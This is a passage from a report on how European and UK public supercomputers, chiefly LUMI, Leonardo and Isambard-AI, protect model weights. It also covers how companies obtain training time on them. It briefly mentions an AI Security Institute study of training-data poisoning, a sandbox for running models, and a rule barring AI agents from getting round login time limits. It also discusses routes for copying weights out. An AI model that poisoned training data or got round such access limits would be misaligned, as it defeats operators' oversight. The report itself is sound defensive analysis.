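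LUMI, which the Finnish national centre CSC runs, accepted keys and refused passwords. Most of its users registered through MyAccessID, a federated identity service that lets people identify themselves with their university or employer login. Federation lets a home institution shut out someone who leaves, but it makes the supercomputer depend on how carefully that institution checks and removes its users. LUMI now also has a login node for the EuroHPC Federation Platform, which is meant to provide one login for many machines. After the 2020 break-ins, such a shared login is safe only with a strong second factor.

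CSC and Cineca both hold certificates under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An outside auditor grants the certificate after checking that an organisation identifies its risks and has a working process for dealing with them. The certificate applies only to the sites and services named in its scope, which may include a data centre or a cloud service but not the supercomputer, so a company should ask for the scope statement. Even a certificate that covers the supercomputer doesn't show who can read the files on it.

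Encryption gives only partial protection. SSH encrypts data on its way to the machine, but shared file systems commonly store users' files unencrypted. A company can encrypt its stored checkpoints, but that does not protect the weights in the chips' memory during training.

CSC has separate services for analysing health records and other sensitive data, in which users work on isolated virtual computers. These services run on cloud servers rather than on LUMI, so they are unsuitable for training large models.

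### The Linux flaws of 2026

On 29 April 2026 a flaw called Copy Fail became public. It allowed anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer to gain administrator access, the same step the intruders had taken in 2020. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned that the flaw affected every mainstream version of Linux with a kernel (the core of the operating system) built since 2017. Working attack code was already public, and no distributor had yet shipped a fixed kernel.

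Such a flaw is a moderate worry on a server with ten trusted users, but on a supercomputer any of several thousand people could exploit it, as could anyone with a stolen login. EGI's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) gave the federation's centres until 13 May to fix or contain the problem or switch off the affected services, and threatened to suspend those that failed to act.

LUMI closed its login nodes on the morning of 30 April and reopened them by 10:30, while jobs continued to run, according to LUMI's *login nodes and the web interface are in maintenance mode*. But Cineca told Leonardo's users in *Access restored for Leonardo and DCGP back in production* (2026) that it had to stop every running job to restart the machine, and that it expected the main GPU section to take another day to return.

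More closures followed as further flaws came to light:

- CSC shut its national machines from 15 to 18 May, according to CSC's *Unscheduled service break on Mahti and Puhti* (2026).
- LUMI closed to users from 6 to 9 July. A day later it had to start patching again because of a new flaw, according to LUMI's *Security maintenance on compute nodes*.
- The Erlangen centre NHR@FAU (2026) closed all its systems on 8 July, after many other centres had done the same, and brought most of them back within two days.
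- Cineca suspended logins to all its clusters on 22 July, as it announced in *Temporary suspension of access to Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW login nodes* (2026).

Closing quickly was the right decision, since the alternative was to leave thousands of users on a machine with a known vulnerability. But a company on a three-month award loses about 3 per cent of it in three days without access, and if the host also stops the jobs, training has to restart from the last checkpoint. Users can sometimes still retrieve their files. During one shutdown of all its clusters, Cineca kept its data-transfer servers open, according to its *Temporary suspension of access and production due to a security vulnerability*.

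Centres vary in how much they tell users about these closures. LUMI said on 10 July that it had no indication of a break-in. In its 22 July announcement, Cineca did not name the flaw or say whether anyone had used it. TU Dresden closed its supercomputers to users for ten days from 31 July. Its *HPC disruption* (2026) gives the cause only as "a fault" but also mentions restoring the systems to a secure state, which might refer to a break-in, a patch or something else.

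### Break-ins elsewhere

Since the 2020 break-ins, no EuroHPC host appears to have publicly reported one on the same scale. Attackers have breached public centres outside Europe in that time.

South Africa's main research supercomputer, Lengau, went offline after a break-in at the end of May 2026. The intruders appear to have accessed users' credentials and keys, but the operator found no evidence that they had taken research data (The Citizen, *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline*, 2026). The science minister later blamed vulnerabilities in the ten-year-old system, which had some parts that their manufacturers no longer fully supported (Mzekandaba, *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*, 2026).

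In November, Japan's Fugaku, once the world's fastest computer, also had to go offline. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* that hackers had planted malware and obtained the details of more than 4,000 users. RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, did not yet know what data had left its network.

A reported breach in China is the case most relevant to model weights, but also the least certain. Early in 2026, someone offered to sell more than ten petabytes of data supposedly taken from the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin, which has over 6,000 users. *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach* (Goel, 2026) relays a CNN report that the thief got in through a compromised remote-access service and copied files for about six months without being noticed. Nobody has confirmed the full claim. If it is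 true, the thief took as much data as 50,000 copies of the 100-billion-weight model described above.

### Who sets the rules, and whether NIS2 applies

The host operates the machine under an agreement with EuroHPC JU, so day-to-day security depends mostly on the host's policy and on national law. The same award may therefore come with different protection in Finland than in Italy.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, sets minimum requirements for the organisations it covers. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024. Covered organisations must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and have plans for handling incidents and keeping services running. They must also use encryption and multi-factor login where appropriate. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within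 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If the incident is likely to disrupt a service, they must also tell its users.

Whether NIS2 applies to a supercomputing centre depends on what kind of organisation it is. The directive covers research organisations of at least medium size, but defines them as bodies whose main goal is applied research or development for commercial use. This leaves out much basic science, as well as educational institutions unless a member state chooses to include them. A centre might still be covered as, for example, a provider of cloud or data-centre services or a public body. A national computing company such as CSC and a university computing centre could therefore have different duties even if they run similar machines.

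NIS2 also divides the organisations it covers into "essential" and "important" entities, with research organisations in the second category. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time but generally act against important ones only after signs of a problem. A company should ask its host in writing whether the host has registered under NIS2, and in which category.

### Reading the terms as a company

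The terms of use at academic centres grew out of publicly funded science, in which users expect to publish, so a company should first check the confidentiality terms. These need to cover its weights, code and data, and bind the host's suppliers as well as its staff. Administrators usually keep the right to look at files when they investigate a fault or a security problem, so a company can reasonably ask how many people have this access and whether the system logs each use.

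Liability is likely to be the weakest point. Academic centres commonly provide their machines as is and do not compensate users for lost jobs or files. As of 2025, LUMI did not back up users' data. Any financial penalties for poor service tend to benefit the funder. Edinburgh's service contract for ARCHER measured how fast staff answered the phone, closed queries and registered users, and Edinburgh owed its public funder no service credits in the quarter that included the ten-day closure. The contract for ARCHER's successor, ARCHER2, added a target of more than 98 per cent availability, which allows about a week of downtime a year.

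Hosts must also obey EU sanctions and export controls, so they may ask for users' nationality or a copy of an identity document and refuse some people access. A start-up with an international team should check the host's access rules before applying, because losing its lead engineer's access could delay the whole run.

When an award ends, the host normally deletes the project's files after a grace period. Ordinary deletion may leave the data on the disk until other data overwrites it, and copies can survive in backups. A company that has encrypted its checkpoints can reduce both risks by destroying the key.

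Hosts rarely publish their audit reports, the results of test break-ins, or how they vet administrators and dispose of old disks. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since the details would help an attacker. But a company can ask to see this information under a confidentiality agreement, and should do so before uploading anything valuable.

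## Isambard-AI and how it protects its users

The builders of Isambard-AI, in Bristol, began in late 2023 with no data centre and few existing users to move. This let them design the security before most of the accounts existed, an advantage over the centres that intruders broke into in 2020. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, runs the machine with government funding.

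### A supercomputer in a car park

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, a little under a quarter as many as JUPITER, which uses the same type. It draws less than 5 megawatts. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the cost of the hardware and the data centre, including power and cooling equipment, at over £200 million. Electricity and staff over an expected life of five or six years bring the total to over £300 million.

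In July 2023 the government asked supercomputing centres whether any could host a large AI machine within a year. The University of Bristol was already preparing a smaller supercomputer, Isambard 3, on a car park at the National Composites Centre on the edge of the city, which had up to 5 megawatts of power available. The university proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs. The government asked for as many as the power supply would allow, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which won the contract in October, fitted 5,448.

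A conventional building would have taken too long, so HPE supplied modular data centres, which arrive in parts by lorry and include their own power and cooling equipment. The first reached the car park on 11 March 2024. Fifteen days later its 168 AI chips, known as phase 1, were running their factory tests again. The other 5,280 chips were to go into a second, larger modular data centre next door.

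McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full machine to be in service by the end of 2024. It switched on in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, and a year later it had served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. Even with the delay, it started only 21 months after the contract. The builders published their two main papers on the machine in 2024, when the security system described in the papers was protecting only the 168 chips of phase 1.

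### Four separate parts

Isambard-AI follows a zero-trust design, in which every user and request must be verified, wherever on the network it comes from. Most supercomputers instead check users at the point of entry and trust the network behind it. Alam, Woods and colleagues describe in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) how they divided the system into zones, following guidance from the American standards agency NIST. Users enter through an access zone, jobs run in a computing zone, and administrators work from a management zone that is not directly accessible to users or from the public internet. Storage and security monitoring have zones of their own.

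These zones are spread over four places, each with its own network.

| Part | Location | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Front Door Services | Public cloud | Check identities, issue certificates, host the user portal |
| Sitewide Services | The National Composites Centre's data centre | Pass connections to the supercomputer, collect logs |
| Modular data centres | The car park | Run the supercomputer, its storage and its management network |
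| Security Services | A separate public-cloud account | Search the logs for attacks, check software for known flaws |

The internet can reach only the front door and one small service in the second part. An attacker who broke into the user portal would still be in a network separate from the supercomputer's and run by a different organisation.

The arrangement weakens sovereignty because it appears to depend on two American companies. The paper's references to AWS services suggest that the public cloud is Amazon's, and Cloudflare protects the public entry point from attack. The model weights stay in Bristol, but an order from US authorities to either company might stop users from logging in. In *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, the University of Bristol bases its claim to sovereignty mainly on open-source software and open standards, which make it easier to change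 supplier, though probably not overnight.

### From login to running job

A researcher at a British university who joins a project on Isambard-AI receives an email invitation from the project's leader, and nobody can register without one. The researcher chooses their university from a list and logs in on its own page through MyAccessID, the federated identity service that LUMI also uses. BriCS never sees the password, so it cannot lose it. Alam and colleagues explain in their slides that the centre does not want to hold users' credentials.

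To work on the machine, the researcher also needs a pair of SSH keys. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* describes the steps. A small program called Clifton opens a browser window for the login and sends the researcher's public key to BriCS. The system looks up the researcher's current projects, signs the key and returns a certificate that lasts 12 hours. The certificate lists the accounts the researcher may use, one for each project.

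The researcher's computer then connects to a jump host, a locked-down machine that only passes connections on. The jump hosts run from read-only software. They work as a group, so staff can patch one while the others carry the traffic. From there the connection goes to a login node picked at random. The researcher submits a job, and the scheduler starts it when enough chips are free. *Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum job length as 24 hours.

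This system would have hindered the 2020 intruders, because a stolen key is useless on Isambard-AI without a current certificate. An attacker who controls the researcher's laptop could still use the certificate until its 12 hours run out, and might get a new one if the browser is still logged in.

It is less certain that every user needs a second factor. Alam and colleagues write that access requires multi-factor login, but BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* says users "may additionally be asked" to set it up. In practice, the requirement may depend largely on what each university asks of its own staff and students.

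MyAccessID mainly serves universities and research institutes, so company employees usually have to log in with an "identity of last resort", an account that BriCS manages itself through a cloud provider. These accounts aren't linked to the employer's own login system, so a start-up should remove departing engineers from the project the day they leave.

BriCS also forbids users to leave sessions running on the login nodes, because such sessions would outlast the certificate. The ban on getting round the time limit explicitly covers AI agents. A company that uses agents to supervise its training runs would therefore need a person to log in every day.

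### How administrators get in

Administrators use the ordinary route only for their own research. For privileged work, each has a second identity in the cloud provider's identity service and proves it with a hardware key, a small device that is hard to copy or steal remotely. Someone at BriCS confirms who the person is before the account becomes active. Alam and colleagues designed the system for about 20 administrators, all from BriCS.

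An administrator joins a private network built with Tailscale, a commercial product, and then passes through a jump host that researchers cannot use. The supercomputer has its own list of permissions, and administrators take on their roles for a limited time. An attacker cannot use a researcher's stolen certificate at any stage of this route.

According to Alam and colleagues, no administrator has power over all services or zones, so one stolen administrator account should expose only part of the system.

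HPE's management software makes this less reassuring. It has limited roles for administrators of individual tenants (groups of users with their own share of the machine), but McIntosh-Smith and colleagues note that it also keeps a "global administrative persona". Whoever holds that role may not control the system that lets users in or the security logs, but they presumably control the supercomputer itself, including the chips that hold a developer's weights during training. A company worried about insiders should ask how many people can take on this role and who reviews how they use it.

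### Outside monitoring and the cut-off

The system sends logs from all its parts to the security zone. NCC Group, a British security company unrelated to the National Composites Centre, watches for threats 24 hours a day. The university's central IT department runs the programs that forward logs from the jump hosts and login nodes, which makes it harder for an intruder or a dishonest member of the Isambard team to hide what they did.

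People outside the Isambard team can also cut users off, so an overnight attack can be stopped without waiting for BriCS staff. The jump hosts have a "kill switch" that can end one suspect user's connection or, in an extreme case, shut everyone out. The web services and the administrators' network have similar switches.

A model could be copied out of Isambard-AI quickly. Isambard (2024), a set of slides by the machine's team, shows a 20-gigabit-a-second link to Britain's academic network, with 200 planned. Copying out a 200-gigabyte model would take 80 seconds at the lower speed and eight seconds at the higher. RAND's SL4 includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave, but neither of the 2024 papers describes such limits.

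Cutting off logins may also fail to stop a job that is already running. The compute nodes refuse incoming connections but can apparently open outgoing ones. When Wright and colleagues trained a small model jointly on Isambard-AI, Isambard 3 and Zenith, their jobs on all three contacted a coordinating server in Amazon's cloud. This is convenient for legitimate users, but a malicious program running under a stolen account might send out checkpoints the same way. MareNostrum 5 blocks outgoing connections, which is safer but less convenient.

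### Speed against isolation

Cloud companies commonly keep customers apart with virtual machines. Each customer's programs run inside a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an attacker who takes over one virtual machine still has to break out of it to reach another customer. The extra layer can slow the chips and the network.

Users' programs on Isambard-AI run directly on the hardware, without a virtual machine, an arrangement known as bare metal. The builders wanted programs to run at full speed across thousands of GPUs, and Alam and colleagues concluded that the usual isolation by virtual machines "cannot be readily adopted" on such a system.

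Several weaker barriers take its place. Each project has its own area of the file system, and Linux accounts and file permissions separate the projects. The management software can assign whole nodes, with four GPUs each, to one tenant. Users with small jobs may share a node, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues accepted that the machine would need ways to isolate them from one another.

The internal network, HPE's Slingshot, adds a hardware barrier. It assigns programs to virtual networks and labels every packet with its network's number. Packets cannot cross from one virtual network to another, and users cannot see or change the labels. Users' programs do not run on the main storage servers, which removes one way of attacking them.

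McIntosh-Smith and colleagues called this "soft" multi-tenancy and expected HPE to strengthen it over time. The term usually describes a system that keeps well-behaved users from interfering with each other but might not stop a determined attacker among them. On Isambard-AI, thousands of people share the login nodes and the main file system. If one of them exploited a flaw like Copy Fail, which turned an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's, no virtual machine would contain the damage.

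The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists theft of model weights among the dangers and describes strong protection without loss of performance as a technical challenge. The government's technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have a joint research programme on the problem.

### The threats and the OFFICIAL tier

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wanted Isambard-AI to withstand "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage" because of its high profile. By sponsored hackers they presumably meant groups working for foreign states. But Alam and colleagues state that only the OFFICIAL tier of Britain's security classifications applies to the machine.

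OFFICIAL is the lowest of the UK government's three classification tiers, below SECRET and TOP SECRET, and covers most of the government's everyday work. The classification policy compares the threats at this level to those facing a large British company with valuable information. The controls are meant to stop attackers with limited resources, such as activists, competent individual hackers and most criminal groups. When the government introduced the tiers in 2014, it acknowledged that foreign intelligence services might target OFFICIAL information, but it chose not to pay for controls that could reliably stop them.

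On RAND's scale, this is roughly SL2 with part of SL3. Leading state groups belong to SL4, so the builders were trying to stop attackers that the normal controls for this tier are not designed to defeat. This is compatible with the machine's classification, which limits what government information it may hold but does not stop the operator from adding stronger protection. But BriCS has published no test showing that Isambard-AI could withstand a state-sponsored group, so developers should not assume that it could.

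The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* forbid any work above OFFICIAL. They allow OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, which is in the same tier but would do more harm if it leaked, only if users apply adequate controls themselves. Commercial models need no government classification, but BriCS similarly provides the standard protection and leaves anything further to the user.

### The AI Security Institute

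The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, influenced Isambard-AI's design from the start. It was still called the AI Safety Institute when the builders wrote their papers. The 2024 slides list it separately from the general schemes for awarding computing time.

Isambard-AI had to meet requirements that a purely academic machine might have avoided. Alam and colleagues wrote that these included rules on access control and cybersecurity, among them the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). The CAF lists the results that good security should achieve, such as controlling who has access and detecting attacks, and assessors judge how far an organisation achieves them. The machine also had to follow the classification policy for some uses. AISI is not part of MyAccessID, so the identity of last resort had to serve AISI staff as well as people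 from companies.

AISI's work on Isambard-AI included a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. AISI's researchers have also created demand for a service that runs a model continuously in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can access.

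### Testing since 2024

BriCS and HPE staff have since tested stronger isolation on a group of nodes they closed to other users. The trial used Kubernetes, a program that manages containers, which are software packages that run separately but share one operating system. Slingshot's fast connections bypass the usual network controls for containers, so Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026, *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*) modified the network software to make each container's access to Slingshot depend on an identifier that programs inside the container cannot change.

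Watson and colleagues first confirmed that containers on the same virtual network could communicate and that containers on different ones could not. They then attempted an attack by giving a third container the network number and service number of one of two other containers and having it try to listen to the traffic between them. The attempt failed because the third container lacked the right identifier. They call this a preliminary penetration test, and it covered only one method of attack.

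Kubernetes added about 0.9 microseconds to the delay for small messages, and the new isolation added no measurable delay beyond that. Large transfers still reached the network's full 200 gigabits a second. This suggests that supercomputers can separate their users better than they usually do without losing much speed. It does not settle whether virtual machines are still needed, because containers on the same node share an operating system.

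The team tried two uses. One was a secure area for sensitive research such as the analysis of medical records, with encrypted disks and no direct connection to the public internet. The other was the sandboxed service for AISI's researchers, which ran the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on eight chips. Anyone can download that model, so the trial is not evidence that AISI or a company has trusted the machine with secret weights.

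Watson and colleagues found a serious weakness in their own setup. Any job that needs the fast network must run with wide privileges, which gives an attacker more to exploit and, in their view, undermines the purpose of the isolation. The network cards can also support only a few isolated services at once. The trial did not test encrypting model weights in the chips' memory. In November 2026 Wright and colleagues still described the Kubernetes service as under development, so a company training a model on the ordinary system should not count on these protections.

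BriCS does not appear to have announced a completed security assessment or a certificate for Isambard-AI. In 2024 the builders planned an independent assessment against the CAF's baseline profile, the less demanding of two that the government uses, followed by ISO 27001, the certificate that CSC and Cineca hold. STFC's *NCSC CAF Experiences* (2025), the listing for a workshop session that July, includes Isambard-AI and NCC Group among the speakers' subjects but gives no result. A company should ask for both the assessment and the certificate, since an outside assessment would be better evidence than a design paper by the system's builders.

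### Shortcomings the builders acknowledged

Alam and colleagues built the system in less than six months with a small team. They acknowledged that the division into zones can be confusing, and they expected it to become harder to manage as services and users were added. Their largest public trial by then was a workshop where 45 people logged in at once. The full machine has over 4,000 users, which is a much harder test of whether the zones can be managed, and BriCS has since automated the setup of accounts, storage and permissions. Automation prevents many mistakes, but an error in the program could give the wrong people access to many projects.

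They were also uneasy about Tailscale. It worked well, but few supercomputing centres had used it, so they might have to write extra software to fit it into their normal administration. They wanted wider international agreement on how far to trust the identities that other institutions vouch for, because MyAccessID left out so many people and the identity of last resort was not federated.

The most important shortcoming for model weights is incomplete encryption. Isambard-AI encrypts logins and the traffic that grants access, but Alam and colleagues noted that the high-performance networks and parallel file systems that carry and store training data and checkpoints are often unencrypted. They cited concerns about performance and function, and described encryption on the supercomputer itself as work in progress. Unless BriCS has since finished that work on the main storage, anyone who gets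 past the file permissions can read any checkpoints that a developer has not encrypted.

### What BriCS promises its users

BriCS's *Shared Responsibility Model* is based on the approach used by commercial clouds. BriCS secures the hardware, software, network and buildings, and users secure their own data and applications. Users must also watch for security incidents affecting them, although a start-up can see very little of what happens on someone else's supercomputer.

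Under the access terms, the university claims no rights over users' material, but it makes no backups of their files and accepts no liability for losing them. It limits its total liability to £1,000 in most cases. It may also share a project's details or material with UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds the machine, or with government authorities that require it. The terms forbid commercial use and require users to make their results freely available, which is a problem for any company that wants to keep its weights secret.

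The University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms* give personal data stronger protection. They require the university to report a breach without undue delay, allow the user to carry out an audit, and delete the data within 60 days of the end of processing. But for security measures, they refer readers to the shared responsibility page, which lists none. The university's duties under these terms apply only to personal data. If someone stole a model trained on computer code or weather records, nothing in the main access terms would oblige the university to tell the model's owner.

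## Who gets time on Britain's AI Research Resource

A company that wants to train a model on Isambard-AI usually applies to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds the machine, rather than to BriCS, which runs it. UKRI takes applications from researchers and businesses through the AIRRPortal website. Start-ups can also apply to Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund for British AI companies. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has overseen AIRR since July 2026, when the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

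Every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Businesses applying to UKRI must also be registered as UK companies. None of these conditions concerns ownership, so the British subsidiary of a foreign group might qualify.

### Routes and award sizes

| Route | Applicants | GPU-hours | Period | Status in December 2026 |
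|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | UK organisations, including companies of any size | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Closed in January |
| AI open access call | UK researchers and AI developers in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed in July |
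| Sovereign AI offer | Start-ups with substantial AI research in the UK | Up to 1 million | Not stated | Round closed |

Gateway is for people who have never used an AI supercomputer and for teams that want to test their code before applying for more time. It offers 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about five GPUs continuously for three months. Rapid Access gives smaller companies 20,000 GPU-hours to develop an AI product before launch. Both are open for applications all year, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

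UKRI has shortened its target times for Rapid Access. In November 2025, it aimed to review applications once a month and to give companies access within two months (UKRI, 2025). By October 2026, it was aiming for weekly reviews and access within two weeks (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Officials check only that the project is in scope, that the machine would add something to it and that the compliance information raises no concerns. A company that has used more than 90 per cent of its hours, and still has time left, can ask once for another 50 per cent, which would bring its total to 30,000 hours.

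Innovator was for larger projects and was the only UKRI route with published terms for large companies. UKRI (2025) expected applicants to have already used a Gateway award. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until the team showed that its plan was feasible and could scale.

The *AI open access call* (2026) offered much bigger awards, all on Isambard-AI, but in fewer subjects: materials science, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The last includes new algorithms and early-stage AI products, so a language-model company's project could probably have qualified under it. Assessors also looked for previous GPU use and evidence that the research could not progress without more GPUs, which favoured experienced teams.

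The call had a total budget of about 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five awards of the maximum size, 1.4 million hours. One such award would run 160 chips, about 3 per cent of the machine, continuously for a year. UKRI also sets usage quotas over the life of each project to keep access fair. These may prevent a company from using its hours on 1,000 chips over two months, even if it would prefer to because that would finish a model much sooner.

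Smaller companies had to choose between this call and the Sovereign AI offer, because UKRI would not consider them for both. With both closed, the most a company can now apply for is the 20,000 hours of Rapid Access. Sovereign AI invites applications for AIRR time on its website but also describes the round there as "officially closed", so a start-up may want to ask before preparing a proposal.

The *Cloud access call* (2026) gave smaller firms another option, offering up to £400,000 of credits per project with approved commercial cloud providers. The pilot accepted applications for only one week in July. The government plans a permanent AIRR Cloud service, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* (2026). A company that takes cloud credits depends on the provider's security instead of BriCS's.

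### Peer review and partial lotteries

Under the open access call, applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Each applicant received up to five proposals and had to score them by a deadline, or UKRI would reject their own. UKRI put applicants into separate pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival.

A rival could still read the proposal. A start-up whose main advantage is an unusual training method should describe that method only in general terms, although this could lower its score for technical credibility.

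UKRI sorted the reviewed proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, and the middle tier could receive whatever was left. If a tier had more good proposals than the budget could cover, UKRI could choose among them partly at random. The Innovator route used the same tiers, but with two outside reviewers for each proposal.

Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours. The top-tier proposals need 1.2 million and receive the full amount, which leaves 800,000. If the middle-tier proposals need 2.4 million, a draw can meet about a third of that demand. If the top tier alone had needed 3 million, some top-tier proposals could have been rejected by chance.

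There is a reasonable case for using a draw. Reviewers can usually agree on which proposals are excellent and which are weak, but the order of those in between depends a lot on who reads them. UKRI stresses that it still relies mainly on expert assessment and that only proposals above a quality threshold enter a draw. But a start-up that loses with nine months of money left may not be able to wait for the next call, as a university group often can, and it can't sensibly hire engineers for a training run that depends on a draw.

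### What a free award costs the company

AIRR awards are subsidies, so they must comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. UKRI therefore limits the share of a business project's costs that the free computing can cover, and the company must pay the rest. Universities are exempt from this requirement.

The limit depends on the company's size and the kind of work. Feasibility studies and industrial research, which seeks new knowledge that might lead to a product, have higher limits. Limits are lower for experimental development, which uses mostly existing knowledge to build or improve a product, because it is closer to the market.

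The minimum project cost is the value of the award divided by the limit, and the company pays the difference between that cost and the award. The open access call gives no price for a GPU-hour, so this example assumes £2, a little less than the $3 that Granted estimates for European machines. At that price, an award of 500,000 hours is worth £1 million. A small company doing industrial research has a limit of 70 per cent, so its project must cost at least £1.43 million, including £429,000 of its own money.

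| Company | Type of work | Limit on free computing | Company's own spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | Industrial research | 70% | £429,000 |
| Micro or small | Experimental development | 45% | £1.22 million |
| Medium-sized | Industrial research | 60% | £667,000 |
| Medium-sized | Experimental development | 35% | £1.86 million |

The type of work changes how much the small company must spend by almost £800,000. Testing a new kind of model could well count as industrial research, while training a familiar kind of model for a nearly finished product looks more like experimental development. For the largest award, 1.4 million hours, the company would have to spend £1.2 million for industrial research or £3.4 million for experimental development.

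Large companies could use the Innovator route, but they faced even tighter limits. Free computing could cover up to half the cost of an industrial research project, so the company had to spend at least as much as the award was worth. For experimental development the limit was 25 per cent, so the company had to spend at least three times the value of the award.

These sums may be less of a burden than they appear, because UKRI welcomes spending on software development and on AI training for staff. A start-up with a dozen engineers at £100,000 a year already spends £1.2 million on their salaries. The rule is hardest on a very small team with a good idea and no investors. If UKRI valued each hour at £4, every figure in the table would double and the rule would be harder to meet.

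Under Isambard's *Schedule 1*, the company must also declare any other public money it has applied for or received for the same costs. A founder who hopes to cover the company's share with a second grant should first check that the rules allow it.

Rapid Access supports products before they reach the market, which seems to conflict with the ban on commercial use in the University of Bristol's access terms. Users with a UKRI award accept UKRI's terms when they log in. Before uploading anything, a company that plans to sell its model should get written confirmation of which terms take precedence.

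### Pauses for urgent national needs

UKRI and BIST can pause the work of anyone with an open access award to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, which offers academics dedicated time on the machines, includes a similar warning.

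Such a power could be justified in a pandemic, for example, when scientists might need thousands of chips at once to study a new virus. Few people would object if a start-up's chatbot had to wait. But the open access call does not define an urgent requirement, limit the length of a pause or promise compensation.

A paused training run can restart from its last checkpoint. The delay may do more harm, since the company still has to pay its engineers and a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. This weakness in assured supply comes from the British government rather than a foreign one. A company with a fixed launch date should have a commercial cloud provider in reserve.

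### The Sovereign AI offer

The government launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 and modelled it on a venture capital firm. It buys shares in start-ups, and it can also give them up to 1 million GPU-hours each. In *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the government named the first six companies to receive computing time:

- Prima Mente builds models of biological data to study brain diseases such as Alzheimer's.
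- Cosine builds coding models for defence and other regulated industries.
- Cursive is working on AI agents that learn from being used.
- Doubleword makes software for running trained models cheaply.
- Twig Bio is training a model to design microbes for manufacturing.
- Odyssey develops "world models", which learn from sights and sounds as well as words.

They received over 3 million GPU-hours between them, an average of about half a million each, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). Cosine was awarded 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI, enough to run 57 chips for a year. Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) described this award as worth millions of pounds, which implies a price of at least £4 an hour, twice the price in the subsidy example.

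Cosine plans to use all of it to enlarge and retrain an existing model, according to its *Building Lumen Sovereign UK industry coalition*. Its co-founder, Yang Li, has spoken of training on old code that runs Britain's most sensitive systems. Isambard-AI accepts nothing classified above OFFICIAL, so Cosine will have to train on any secret code somewhere else.

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for judging applications: the company's relevance to British capability, its growth prospects, its technical quality and ambition, and its real need for computing power. The company must do substantial AI research in the UK but need not do all of it there. Odyssey, for example, also operates in California. Recipients go through due diligence, and Sovereign AI expects them to obey UK copyright law, which could restrict the data a language-model developer can train on.

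The computing is "fully funded", but some recipients have agreed to give the government a right of first refusal in return. Such a right normally lets its holder take up an investment before the company can offer it to anyone else on the same terms. The government argues that the public should share in the gains if a company does well with public computing. That seems fair, but the right has a drawback for founders, because an outside investor may be reluctant to spend weeks negotiating a deal that the state can then take over.

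The government's announcement did not name the companies that agreed to this. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that the fund has an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round. That is weaker than a right to invest ahead of others, so the terms may differ between companies.

### More requests than the machine has hours

Start-ups submitted over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in the offer's first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is 1.4 times the 48 million or so GPU-hours that all 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI would supply in a year if they ran nonstop and had no other users.

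The figure probably overstates how much computing time applicants needed. The time is free, so they have little reason to ask for less than they might use, and the first round of any new scheme attracts demand that has built up over years. But even if applicants needed only half the hours they requested, they would still take up 70 per cent of the machine.

The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the computing time set aside for these start-ups, but did not give the new total in GPU-hours. In March, Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* had valued start-up access at around £20 million a year. At £2 to £4 per GPU-hour, that buys 5 to 10 million hours, so the doubled allocation would be 10 to 20 million. On this rough estimate, the fund could meet 15 to 30 per cent of the hours requested in those three months, using a fifth to two-fifths of Isambard-AI's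 capacity.

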